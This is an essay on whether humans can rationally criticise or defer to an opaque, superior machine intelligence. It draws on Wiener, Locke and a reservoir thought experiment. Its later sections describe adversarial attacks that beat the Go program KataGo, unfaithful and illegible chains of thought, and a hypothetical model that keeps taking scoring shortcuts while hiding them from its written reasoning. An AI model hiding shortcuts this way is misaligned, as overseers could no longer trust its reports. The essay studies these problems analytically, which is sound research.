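# Whether humans can rationally criticise a superior machine intelligence whose reasoning means nothing to them

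## The argument that a superior intelligence would be beyond criticism

Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, granted that machines are "theoretically subject to human criticism" but warned that the criticism might have no effect "until long after it is relevant". Wiener was a mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, and the computers he had in mind played checkers. A harder version of his worry concerns a machine that judges better than any human being and whose reasoning means nothing to humans. Whether anyone could rationally criticise such a machine, or rationally accept its verdicts, are questions in epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge and justified belief. They are partly older than computers, since people have always had to decide what to do about experts whose reasoning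 they cannot follow.

Wiener's own argument was about speed. A machine can escape its makers' control without being cleverer than they are, if it works so fast that they understand what it did only after it has finished. He allowed that people might never build a machine whose behaviour they could not work out "sooner or later", but later could mean years or generations. Similarly, a driver can see a wall and reach for the brake too late to avoid hitting it.

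Learning made the problem worse. The simplest game-playing programs of the day gave fixed weights to factors such as pieces won and freedom of movement, and played whichever move scored highest. A learning program periodically reviewed the record of past games and changed the weights to fit the winning games. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, a checkers program could beat the person who had written it. He concluded that such techniques leave the designer and operator without an effective understanding of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions. They may still be able to switch it off, but they will not know when to do so. He compared them to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he has no sense of where his limbs are.

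Arthur Samuel, the IBM computer scientist who wrote the best-known checkers program, took the opposite view. "Nothing comes out which has not been put in", he wrote in the journal *Science* a few months later (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that, malfunctions aside, any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's. If that were so, a critic of the machine could always argue with the person who programmed it.

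In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum quoted Wiener's passage and said the situation it described was "now upon us". He thought many computer systems no longer had an author with whom a user could disagree. Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics, was based on explicit theories, so a user who thought a result was wrong, and had ruled out a programming error, could dispute a particular piece of mathematics. But teams of programmers had patched together the large systems on which the military and the government relied over years and then moved on, and nobody understood how the systems worked any more. Weizenbaum wrote that for these there was "no theory with which one can agree or disagree". By comparison, when his father ended arguments by saying "it is written", Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine its author and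 disagree.

### The argument in six steps

Neither Wiener's worry nor Weizenbaum's depends on the machine being right. If the machine is also assumed to be right, there is an argument that human criticism of it would be irrational, which is much worse than being late or ill-informed. The argument is reconstructed from several authors, none of whom has put it in quite this form.

1. The machine is more reliable than any human on the matters it judges.
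2. Its reasoning has no meaning for humans.
3. Rational criticism of a judgement needs either a fault found in the reasoning behind it or a judgement at least as reliable as the machine's.
4. Humans have neither.
5. So human criticism of the machine is irrational.
6. Accepting what one cannot assess is irrational too, so human thought fails either way.

Step 4 is meant to follow from steps 1 and 2, on the grounds that humans cannot find the fault because they cannot read the machine's reasoning, and cannot match its judgement because its judgement is better. Step 5 follows from steps 3 and 4. Step 6 rests on a separate principle about acceptance, so someone could accept steps 1 to 5 and still reject step 6.

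In a hypothetical case, a water authority uses a machine to judge whether its reservoirs are safe to keep in service, and the machine recommends closing one that lies above a town. When the staff ask for a reason, they get several million numbers that nobody can interpret. Inspectors have checked past judgements of this kind by later draining the reservoirs and opening up the dams. They found that the machine had been right 95% of the time, while the best human engineers, judging the same dams, had been right 70% of the time.

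Those two figures measure *reliability*, the share of a source's answers that are correct on a given kind of question. A machine is *superior*, in the sense of step 1, when it is more reliable than any human on a stated range of questions, by a stated standard. A superior machine can still make mistakes (this one is wrong about five dams in every hundred), and a machine that is superior on questions about dams may be very unreliable on questions about divorce.

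Step 2 is first a claim about *opacity*. A process is opaque when it works in steps that a human cannot follow or survey, whether or not anyone can check the result. Opacity differs from secrecy. John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy*, a paper on government by algorithm, separates the worry that officials covertly collect and use people's data from the worry that the system works in ways inaccessible to human reason. Even if the water authority published all its data and every one of the several million numbers, the second worry would remain.

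Opacity also differs from unreliability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of people who publish in the field, asked whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the "true reasons" for a system's choice. It defined these as a correct and understandable account of how the system decided, whether or not the decision was correct. Only 20% of the 912 people who answered gave this better than even odds. Their answers do not indicate how often they expect the systems to be right.

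The survey concerned typical systems in a particular year. Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the much stronger claim that some decisions of a superintelligent system could never be explained, even in principle. The computer scientist's example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages on the basis of a hundred facts about the applicant. An explanation that lists all hundred, with their weights, is accurate and useless. One that mentions only the top two is readable, but it is false to what happened, because the other 98 counted too and without them the decision might have gone the other way. For some decisions of an advanced system, in Yampolskiy's view, no explanation will be both fully accurate and comprehensible, and no human will completely understand the accurate ones. If that is right, Wiener's "sooner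 or later" becomes never. ("No meaning" can also be a claim about something other than opacity: that the reasoning uses concepts humans lack, that it has no content even for the machine, or that it has no purpose.)

Steps 3 and 5 are about *criticism*, which here means giving a reason against a claim, a method or a purpose. *Critique*, by contrast, means examining the standards by which people judge claims and the limits within which those claims hold, which is roughly how Immanuel Kant used the word in his critique of reason. An engineer who replies to the machine that the dam is sound is criticising. If she instead asks who decided what counts as a safe dam, or whether the figure of 95 in 100 holds for dams of this age, she is engaging in critique. Step 3 gives conditions for rejecting a verdict, and it is an open question whether they apply to someone who is examining the standard used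 to reach it.

Step 6 is about *deference*, which means believing something because a source says it, as people often do. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper on how people respond to AI systems that display their reasoning, links deference to the perception that the other party is more capable. Its example is patients who trust clinicians for their training and experience. This trust does not seem irrational, which is one reason the last step of the argument needs more defence than it usually gets.

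### Three charges of irrationality

Steps 5 and 6 depend heavily on the word "irrational", which covers three separate charges. The reservoir case can provide an example of someone accused of each.

The engineer has walked the dam, found no seepage or cracking, and concluded that the machine is wrong. She can write down her reasons, and a colleague can go and check them. The charge against her is that she *believes against the stronger evidence*. If each dam is simply safe or unsafe, and she and the machine make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on about 320 of 1,000 dams. The machine will be right in about 285 of those cases, or 89%, and she will be right in the other 35. A bystander who knows only that they disagree should bet on the machine, and it is hard to see why she should bet differently merely because one of the opinions is hers. Benjamin Lange's *Epistemic Deference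 to AI* (2025) warns against this failing, an "irrational scepticism" that rejects better judgements in favour of less reliable human reasoning. Jonathan Matheson's *Why Think for Yourself?* (2022) makes a similar point about inquiry in general, arguing that someone who is serious about a question should reach the answer by the best route available, which is seldom to work it out alone.

A man who lives below the dam also rejects the recommendation. His family has been in the valley for four generations, the reservoir has always been there, and he feels sure that it will hold. He may turn out to be right, but his position is an example of *irrationalism*, which rests a claim on feeling, intuition or tradition instead of reasons that others can assess. Weizenbaum expected similar and worse reactions from people who live under systems they cannot question. He thought that perceptive individuals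 in such a society would feel a kind of impotence and fall victim to "mindless rage". But this prediction about how people will feel does not establish that they have run out of reasons. Even if steps 3 and 4 are both true, they show at most that the engineer weighed her evidence badly. To conclude that she is being irrationalist, one must also assume that people who cannot read the machine's reasoning have only feeling to go on.

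The official who signs the closure order agrees with the machine. He has never asked about its record, would not know where to look it up, and would have signed an order to keep the reservoir open just as readily. His failing is *blind deference*, which means accepting a verdict without any means of assessing it or its source. By the figures above he is probably right, but blind deference is a failing even when the verdict is correct. Wiener thought this the main hazard. In a 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he described the danger from computers as "essentially intellectual laziness". Weizenbaum saw it in policy makers who had handed their decisions to a technology they did not understand while keeping up the illusion that they were still deciding.

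In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger feared that societies would become unable to interpret their world "in terms that are meaningful to them", and that people who got used to "merely accepting the results" might lose the capacity for thought itself. In a later column, quoted in Wisdom of Crowds' *the people v the oracle*, he, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher contrasted this with Enlightenment science, which people trusted because each step of a repeatable experiment had passed a test. By the time of *Genesis*, his last book, written with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, he feared a return to "premodern acceptance of unexplained authority", a phrase that appears in Publishers Weekly's review. These arguments support step 6, provided that testing each step is the only way to earn trust.

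The three defendants have broken different rules, and none has broken all three. Someone who uses one word for all of it can show that the engineer is outweighed, then speak as though she had abandoned reason like the man in the valley, and then condemn the official for not thinking like her. Lange also names two dangers, irrational scepticism and blind deference, but holds that people can avoid both. According to the six-step argument, they cannot. In *Authority*, Charles Willard (1990) found a similar bind in public reliance on human experts, where it is presumptively rational to acquiesce but deference closes off debate. The problem therefore arises even without machines, although people can usually press a human expert for a reason.

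### Where the objections fall

Objections to step 1 concern how anyone could know that it is true. To establish that the machine is the better judge, humans, who are by hypothesis the worse ones, need a standard to measure it by and grounds for thinking that the measurement applies to the case at hand. Inspectors arrived at the figure of 95 in 100 by opening up dams. If most of those dams were concrete and this one is an earth bank, the figure may not apply to it. This objection weakens the reason to prefer the machine's judgement about the reservoir, but it does not show that the judgement is wrong.

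Step 2 can be challenged in two ways. Optimists about interpretation will argue that humans could translate the reasoning, or enough of it, given time and better tools, and that Yampolskiy's limits do not apply to the decisions that matter. One could also question whether the several million numbers count as reasoning, or the output as a judgement, if nothing in those numbers could ever mean anything to any human.

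Step 3 draws the most objections, because it allows only two routes to rational criticism and there may well be others. The authority could drill into the dam and look at the core, which would test the machine's answer without having to follow its reasoning. Or the townspeople might accept everything the machine predicts and still object to the closure, because they would rather live with a small risk of flood than a certain shortage of water. They would be criticising the purpose behind the recommendation, and the machine's record of being right about dams is not obviously relevant to that criticism.

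Step 4 does not follow from the first two steps, because a source that is less reliable over a whole kind of question can still be better placed on a single occasion. Suppose the engineer knows that a contractor fitted a faulty pressure gauge last week and that the machine takes its readings from it. She is still right about dams in general only 70 times in 100, but this week she has information about this dam that the machine lacks. Lange counts a reason that the system plausibly did not consider among the grounds for withholding deference. Theories of authority differ on how far such reasons should count against a superior source.

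Some objectors would accept the first four steps but still resist step 5, because there is more to criticism than holding the opposite belief. The engineer might think the machine is probably right and still raise her objection so that somebody has to answer it. Her *standing* to do so, meaning her entitlement to raise a criticism and have it answered, may not depend on her reliability. Danaher makes a related argument about legitimacy, adapted from the political philosopher David Estlund. Estlund worried that if outcomes make decisions legitimate, and some group has better access to the right outcomes, then legitimacy seems to favour giving that group power. Danaher replaces the group with algorithms, and argues that relying on them threatens legitimacy because it limits people's chances to take part in public decisions and to understand them. His argument has a similar structure to steps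 1 to 5, but its conclusion is about who may rightfully govern. A person could be unreasonable about the dam and still have a right to a hearing.

Step 6 remains, and its clearest opponents are philosophers who would accept much of what precedes it. In *Epistemic Dependence*, John Hardwig (1985) holds that the layman is the expert's inferior in the expert's own field, and that rationality therefore sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself. This supports the case against the engineer. But Hardwig also holds that people have good reason to believe something if they have good reason to think that others have good reason to believe it, and on that view it is not irrational for the layman to defer.

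Steps 1 and 6 also raise a difficulty when taken together. If people know that the machine has been right 95 times in 100, then an official who looks up that figure before signing has assessed the source, though not the reasoning, and is no longer deferring blindly. If nobody knows it, the engineer has no stronger evidence to defy. A defender of the whole argument must therefore describe what people could know about the machine that would condemn the engineer without excusing the official. One reply is that step 6 requires an assessment of the claim itself, and that checking a track record, however long, assesses only the source of the claim.

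## What superiority consists in and how humans could establish it

In the reservoir case, step 1 rests on two averages, 95% for the machine and 70% for the best engineers, which can hide differences between kinds of dam. Suppose that of the 1,000 dams the inspectors opened up, 900 were concrete and 100 were earth banks. The machine judged 891 of the concrete dams and 59 of the earth banks correctly, 950 in all. The engineers judged 70% of each kind correctly, including 70 of the earth banks. The machine is far superior over the whole range, but someone worried about an earth bank should still ask an engineer.

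A defender of the argument could reply that a truly superior machine would be better on every kind of dam, but humans could still criticise such a machine. Suppose it also estimates how much water seeps through each dam and is always 10% too high, while engineers working alone miss by 30%, sometimes high and sometimes low. The machine is closer on every dam. But an engineer who has compared its old estimates with the measured flows can divide its next one by 1.1 and get a better answer. She needs the machine's estimate to do this, but she has still found a fault in it.

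### Errors that nobody can predict

To rule out criticism of this sort, the machine would need what Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, calls *epistemic efficiency*. His *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, defines an agent as epistemically efficient relative to you, within a domain, if you cannot predict whether its estimates will be too high or too low.

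An efficient agent can still be wrong. A superintelligence might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in a star. But no human should expect to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high, because the superintelligence could use the same reasoning to lower its estimate. Yudkowsky compares this to the prices of heavily traded shares. They are sometimes badly wrong, but anyone who claims they can reliably predict 10% moves a month ahead is almost certainly mistaken.

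If the reservoir machine were efficient relative to the engineer, step 4 would be true of her, at least regarding the machine's beliefs. She might know that about five of its next hundred verdicts will be wrong, but she would have no idea which five, so she would have no reason to give against any one of them. Neither superiority on average nor superiority on every kind of dam puts her in this position.

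Efficiency is relative to a particular critic and domain. Yudkowsky advises ordinary people to treat a modern chess program as efficient in its choice of moves and to conclude, when a move looks like a mistake, that they have missed something. He makes an exception for grandmasters with hours to think. So a grandmaster may be able to criticise a program's moves when an ordinary player can't. The program's skill at chess is also no reason to trust its judgement about dams.

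Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion under the entry that people who write about superintelligence usually mean systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, whereas efficiency is more like being smarter in every way. Yudkowsky replied that efficiency is plausible given enough raw cognitive power, though he agreed that it is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs. The argument that humans cannot criticise a superior machine does need the assumption of efficiency.

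One commenter there tried to derive efficiency from superintelligence. The argument was that a superintelligence would correct any bias it knew about and would predict its own errors better than humans could, so humans could never predict an error it had left in place. The assumption about predicting its own errors is weak, because a machine might be much better than people at a task and still be worse than they are at predicting where it will go wrong.

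### A predictable mistake in Go programs

The board game Go is a real example. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Programs have been beating the best professionals since 2016. David Wu's KataGo, released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program to defeat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

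The second program learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could feed positions into KataGo's neural network and see the output, but not the numbers inside. It first learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all, and the researchers blocked it with a simple rule and started training again. The program then found a trick that was much harder to stop. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it.

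The ring attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. The attacking program was otherwise weak enough for amateurs to beat.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, studied the attacker's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

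For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was above 99%, and it often fell sharply only one move before the capture. Anyone who knows about the attack can predict that the estimate will be far too high. KataGo is therefore not efficient relative to Pelrine, although it would win easily if Pelrine played normally. Professionals and enthusiasts had been using KataGo for about three years, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness. A failed search for predictable errors is therefore fairly weak evidence that a machine is efficient.

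Researchers have since tried to repair the weakness. Wu started a small share of KataGo's practice games from ring positions that he and others had set up by hand. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the resulting program and tried two further repairs. In one, they trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the usual type caused the weakness. Training on an attack did protect a program against that attack, but none of the repairs withstood newly trained attackers.

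| Repair | Positions the defender examined per move | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions (December 2023 version) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, against the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
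| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made attacks take more computing and succeed less reliably, as the 4% indicates. But the separate attacker still needed less than 5% of the computing that went into the defender. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that mixes the two designs and loses less often to the original ring attack, but Tseng and colleagues report that a network of this kind was still vulnerable. They also found that a human expert could carry out several of the new attacks by hand. This may be getting harder, however. Pelrine beats the December 2023 version of KataGo in a game on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, but KataGo examines only one position per move in that game.

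In Go Magic's March 2026 interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but that as a research question the issue is "still unsolved". He tentatively suggested that the network has learned rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for groups that loop back on themselves. People can usually grasp the idea from a few examples, whereas the network seems to need examples of every variation, and there are too many to cover. KataGo's practice games switched to transformer networks in August 2026, according to its published training log. These networks are stronger players, but the experience of Tseng and colleagues gives little reason to think that a new type of network will remove the weakness by itself.

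KataGo is still a strong player. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human, won a three-game series against it, which PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called a surprising and encouraging sign. But he started each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and still lost the first one badly. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a match report from a Guangzhou newspaper, adds that he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. The reporter also writes that when an AI leaves a group of its stones undefended, human opponents feel almost certain that it has a reply ready, and so they avoid fights. They are usually right, but when KataGo leaves its stones undefended in a ring attack, it is making a blunder.

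The post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that programs which strong humans can beat like this should not be called superhuman. It seems better to state the range of games in which a program is superior. KataGo is superior in the games people ordinarily play, but was not in games where the opponent might try anything.

This case supports only a limited conclusion. KataGo plays with a fixed network and doesn't learn from its defeats, so it can keep losing in the same way, whereas a machine that did learn might lose that way only once. Pelrine also learned the weakness from a program that had used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training, rather than finding it by thinking hard about Go. Still, the case shows that a machine can be much better than every human at something without being efficient relative to them, so a defender of the six steps needs a further argument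 to get from superiority to efficiency.

### Locke on how to recognise a revelation

The rules of Go determine who has won, so there is no dispute about whether KataGo is generally stronger than professionals or about whether it lost to Pelrine. If a machine judges dams, people have to score its verdicts themselves, but they can do this without understanding its reasoning. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the example of someone from the eleventh century who is shown the blueprint for a modern air conditioner. This person would not recognise the design as a way to cool a room, but could feel that the room was cooler once the air conditioner was running. If the machine predicts that a dam will last a thousand years, nobody now alive will find out whether it was right, and the best they can do is extrapolate from its record on questions they can check.

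People who mark the machine's answers have to use their own standards, which is a problem for anyone who thinks the machine has made those standards obsolete. The English philosopher Locke discussed a similar problem about messages from God in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. He returned to it in a chapter on "enthusiasm", by which he meant confidence in one's own private revelations. Boespflug and Pasnau note in *Locke on Enthusiasm* that this was one of the few chapters he added to the book, in the fourth edition of 1700.

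Locke accepted that whatever God reveals is certainly true. But someone who receives a message can use only reason to decide whether it comes from God and what it means. The message can therefore be no more credible than the case that it is a revelation and that they have understood it. If someone is 90% sure that the message is genuine and, independently, 90% sure that they have understood it, the message by itself provides only 81% assurance.

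Locke used this to work out what revelation can overrule. It can overrule opinions that are only probable. It can also establish what Locke called things "above reason", which reason cannot show to be either true or false, such as the resurrection of the dead. But it cannot convince anyone that a body is in two distant places at once, because people will always be more certain that this is impossible than that the message is genuine and they have read it correctly.

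When Locke wrote that "Reason must be our last judge and guide in everything", he meant that people must use reason to find out whether a supposed revelation really is one, not that they should reject every revelation they could not prove for themselves. He accused the enthusiasts of arguing in a circle, because they believed a thing on the grounds that it was a revelation, and took it to be a revelation because they believed it so firmly. He pointed out that in the Bible even Gideon asked for a sign when an angel was in front of him.

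The same argument applies to the reservoir machine. The officials' reason to defer to it is its record of verdicts, which inspectors marked right or wrong by human standards. Suppose the machine's next verdict is that human standards for judging dams are worthless. If the officials believe it, they can no longer rely on the inspectors' marks to say that the machine was right about 95 dams in 100, so they lose their only reason to believe the new verdict. Locke made a similar objection to giving up reason to make way for revelation, which he compared to putting out one's eyes in order to see better through a telescope.

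Asking the machine to assess its own reliability would not help, for the same reason that strength of feeling did not help the enthusiasts. A second machine could assess the first, but someone would then have to establish that the second was reliable.

This does not help the engineer. Her opinion that the dam is sound is only probable, and Locke would have expected her to give way, since the machine is right in most of their disagreements. The machine could win every argument of this kind without casting doubt on the inspectors' methods. The argument from Locke works only against the sweeping version of step 5, that human reasoning has become worthless as a basis for criticism. Someone who believes that cannot also have good grounds for step 1, and to go on believing step 1 without grounds would be blind deference.

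### How much a machine could correct

The best reply is that people often use a standard to certify a source and then let the source correct that standard, and doing so isn't self-defeating. Early thermometers had to agree at least roughly with people's sense of hot and cold, or nobody would have trusted them. But today, if tepid water feels hot to someone who has just come in from the snow, they will believe the thermometer.

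KataGo has corrected people in a similar way. Players had been trying to work out the best play on a 7-by-7 board since at least the 1990s. According to Wu, KataGo confirmed many of their lines but also found a surprising move that gains Black a point under Japanese rules. The ordinary version of KataGo did very badly on a famous problem from an early eighteenth-century Japanese collection, but after Wu trained it specially on that problem, it found new moves. People then used it to test their own ideas and extend the analysis. Wu thinks that for a while people and KataGo together were a little better than either alone.

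In both examples, people changed some of their judgments but kept the ones they needed to check the correction. KataGo changed players' minds about which moves were good, but not about how to count the score. Thermometers changed people's minds about tepid water, but if the first ones had shown ice as hotter than boiling water, people would have thrown them away.

The officials can calculate how many dams they could remove from the record and still know that the machine is superior. Suppose the machine reports that the inspectors' method misreads certain kinds of concrete, and the officials strike the affected dams off the list. In the worst case for the machine, it had been marked right and the engineers wrong on every one of these dams. It starts with 950 correct verdicts to the engineers' 700. After 100 deletions it still leads by 850 to 700, out of 900, and only after 250 are they level,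 at 700 each out of 750. If they delete fewer than 250 dams, the officials can accept the correction and still know that the machine is superior on the dams that remain. From 250 onwards they would have to look at which dams they had deleted, and if the machine has cast doubt on all 1,000, no dams remain on which to compare it with the engineers.

The certificate can lapse much sooner for a particular kind of dam. If the deletions include all 100 earth banks, the record contains no evidence about them, however good the machine's overall score.

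The machine's record is also only on dams, and it might still be poor at judging methods of inspection. So before the inspectors rewrite their methods, they should ask the machine for something they can test in a way they still trust, just as a computer can check each line of a proof. They could, for example, send samples of the suspect concrete to a laboratory.

Humans might replace all their standards in this way, a few at a time, using the old ones to certify the new ones until none of the originals were left. The people at the end would still have standards they had reason to accept, and they could use these to criticise the machine. But people would have to keep checking throughout, because if each correction independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are all right is only about 60%.

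## What it would mean for machine reasoning to be meaningless

The inspectors can mark a verdict right or wrong without following the reasoning that led to it. Step 2 of the argument is about the reasoning itself, which supposedly has no meaning for humans. That could be any of four claims:

- The reasoning is *opaque*, because it has steps that humans cannot follow or survey.
- It uses *concepts that humans lack*.
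- It has *no content for the machine*, which is handling symbols that mean nothing to it.
- It has *no purpose*, so there is no good answer to the question of what it is for.

A machine could fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others, and they have very different consequences for a would-be critic.

### Steps that nobody can survey

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave the usual definition of opacity in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the parts that bear on whether to believe the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible ever to know them all.

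By this definition, even routine processes can be opaque. Fazi (2021), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a collection on algorithmic thought, quotes an estimate that a modern computer can do a trillion steps in the time a human takes to do one. If the human needs a second per step, one second of the computer's work would take them almost 32,000 years. So if a computer spends a second adding up invoices, the calculation is essentially opaque to humans, who don't live long enough to follow every step. But nobody would call it meaningless, since a child could understand any one of the steps.

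If the reservoir machine is a neural network, its individual steps are simple too, because they are mostly multiplications and additions. The engineer lacks a description of what millions of these steps achieve together, at a level between a single multiplication and the final verdict.

Many recent AI systems appear to show their reasoning. *Reasoning models* are language models that write a long passage of text, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. If that text is the reasoning, an engineer can read it and look for mistakes.

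### Whether the written reasoning is the reasoning

Sometimes nobody can read the text of a machine's reasoning. A commenter in the forum discussion *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The commenter doubts that this is an efficient private code, since such a code would be unlikely to repeat a word, and suggests that o3's style drifted because nothing in its training rewarded it for writing like a human. Another commenter compares such text to their own illegible notes. An outsider might learn to read text that works like private notes, but if the style has merely drifted, some of the words may have no meaning to learn.

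In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose looked for illegible text in the reasoning of 14 models. Most produced some, then switched to readable prose for the final answer. Anthropic's Claude models were the exception. The reasoning became less legible on harder questions. When Jose made a model answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, so the illegible parts seem to have helped. But when models answered the same question many times, the less legible attempts were no more or less accurate than the others.

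Reasoning in ordinary language is hard to mark as valid or invalid, so in *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used a puzzle in which a program could check every line of reasoning. They trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how the standard search method A* had explored it, and the solution.

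A* keeps a list of squares it has discovered but not yet explored. It gives each one the score *g* + *h*, where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the square and the goal, ignoring walls. A square that is 3 steps from the start, and 4 columns and 2 rows from the goal, scores 3 + 6 = 9. A* explores the square with the lowest score, adds its neighbours to the list, and repeats until it reaches the goal. The trained models wrote their own search record before each solution, and the checking program rejected any record that broke the rules, for example by exploring a wall or jumping to a square that wasn't adjacent.

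The models often produced a correct solution after a faulty record. One model was trained on mazes with randomly placed walls and solved 56.2% of new mazes of that type, but its record was faulty for almost a fifth of the mazes it solved. Another was trained on tree-like mazes, which have no loops, then tested on mazes that needed longer searches than any in its training data. It solved 16.2% of the hardest group, and nearly half of those solutions followed a faulty record.

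The researchers then shuffled the training records, so that each maze came with the record of a search through some other maze. The new models learned to write records that had the right form but were never valid for the maze they were given. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes that each model solved.

| Test mazes | Trained on tree-like mazes, correct records | Trained on tree-like mazes, shuffled records | Trained on random walls, correct records | Trained on random walls, shuffled records |
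|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-like (same method as in training) | 79.9 | 83.3 | 40.8 | 45.8 |
| Tree-like (Kruskal's method) | 83.2 | 85.0 | 44.6 | 51.0 |
| Tree-like (depth-first method) | 54.0 | 52.6 | 19.9 | 29.0 |
| Cave-like | 0.0 | 11.7 | 62.1 | 95.4 |
| Random walls | 0.0 | 0.2 | 56.2 | 89.1 |

Models trained on shuffled records, which described the wrong mazes, did about as well as the others, and sometimes much better. But a model trained on tree-like mazes and their solutions, with no records, solved only 10% of new mazes of the same type, so writing even a mismatched record first evidently helped a great deal.

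The reason is unclear. When the researchers shuffled only some of the records, accuracy dropped, but it recovered as the shuffled share approached 100%. *Position* (2025), a paper that urges researchers to stop describing such text as thinking, suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data helps, whatever the pattern means.

Rewarding correct answers did not make the records more truthful either. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave the random-wall model with correct records further training of this kind, its accuracy on random-wall mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its records that were valid fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) supports the same general point. It also reports that training on example texts made a model more likely to write out concrete steps and explicit calculations, so developers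 have some influence over how checkable the text looks.

These were mostly small models working on one kind of puzzle, although the results were similar when Valmeekam and colleagues retrained a larger, general-purpose model. Text that means nothing to a reader can still affect a model's answer. Jose's models did worse without their illegible passages, and the maze models needed their irrelevant records.

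Readable text could also leave out what matters. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, meaning a way of scoring well without doing the task as intended. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts, or by taking just as many without mentioning them. Someone who saw only the text could not tell which had happened.

This makes step 3 of the argument harder to satisfy than it looks. Suppose the reservoir machine writes a page of clear English and the engineer finds a mistake in one sentence. The machine's verdict may not have depended on that sentence, just as many of the maze solutions did not depend on a valid record. In Humphreys's terms, the process is still opaque to her even if she understood every word on the page, because she does not know which elements of the process are relevant.

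The text might still help her. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) argue in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that we should judge a model's written reasoning partly by its effect on weaker models that read it. The engineers could run a similar test on themselves by judging some old dams with the machine's text and some without it. If they did better with the text, they would have learned something about dams from it, whether or not it described how the machine reached its verdict.

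### Concepts that humans lack

So far the obstacle has been the number of steps, or not knowing which ones matter. Another obstacle would arise if the machine used categories that humans lack. The engineer thinks in terms of seepage, cracking and settlement, but the machine might rely on a combination of four hundred measurements that predicts collapse very well and corresponds to nothing engineers have had reason to name. Then even a short and complete account of its reasoning would contain a term she did not understand.

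Fazi, a philosopher of technology, argues that human and machine ways of abstracting are *incommensurable*, meaning that they have no common measure. On this view, deep-learning systems are hard to explain because their abstractions do not translate into human ones. She takes the term from the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who introduced it in 1962 to discuss whether people can compare rival scientific theories.

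In his later work Kuhn insisted that failing to translate a language is different from failing to learn it. No term in modern chemistry translates "phlogiston", the substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things gave off. But historians can learn to use the word as those chemists did, and then explain what was wrong with the theory. Fazi's claim allows that humans could similarly learn to follow machine reasoning they can't translate, since she writes that deep-learning systems are "currently" and "in part" beyond what humans can express.

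An experiment with AlphaZero indicates that people can learn at least some machine concepts. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. Lisa Schut and colleagues described the experiment in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They compared the network's internal activity for a line of play it preferred with its activity for a worse line, and looked for a pattern that reliably separated the two. They treated each such pattern as a candidate concept.

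To find concepts that might be new to humans, they then kept only candidates that AlphaZero's games accounted for better than top human games did. To find concepts that could be taught, they showed a weaker network example positions and checked whether it then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions.

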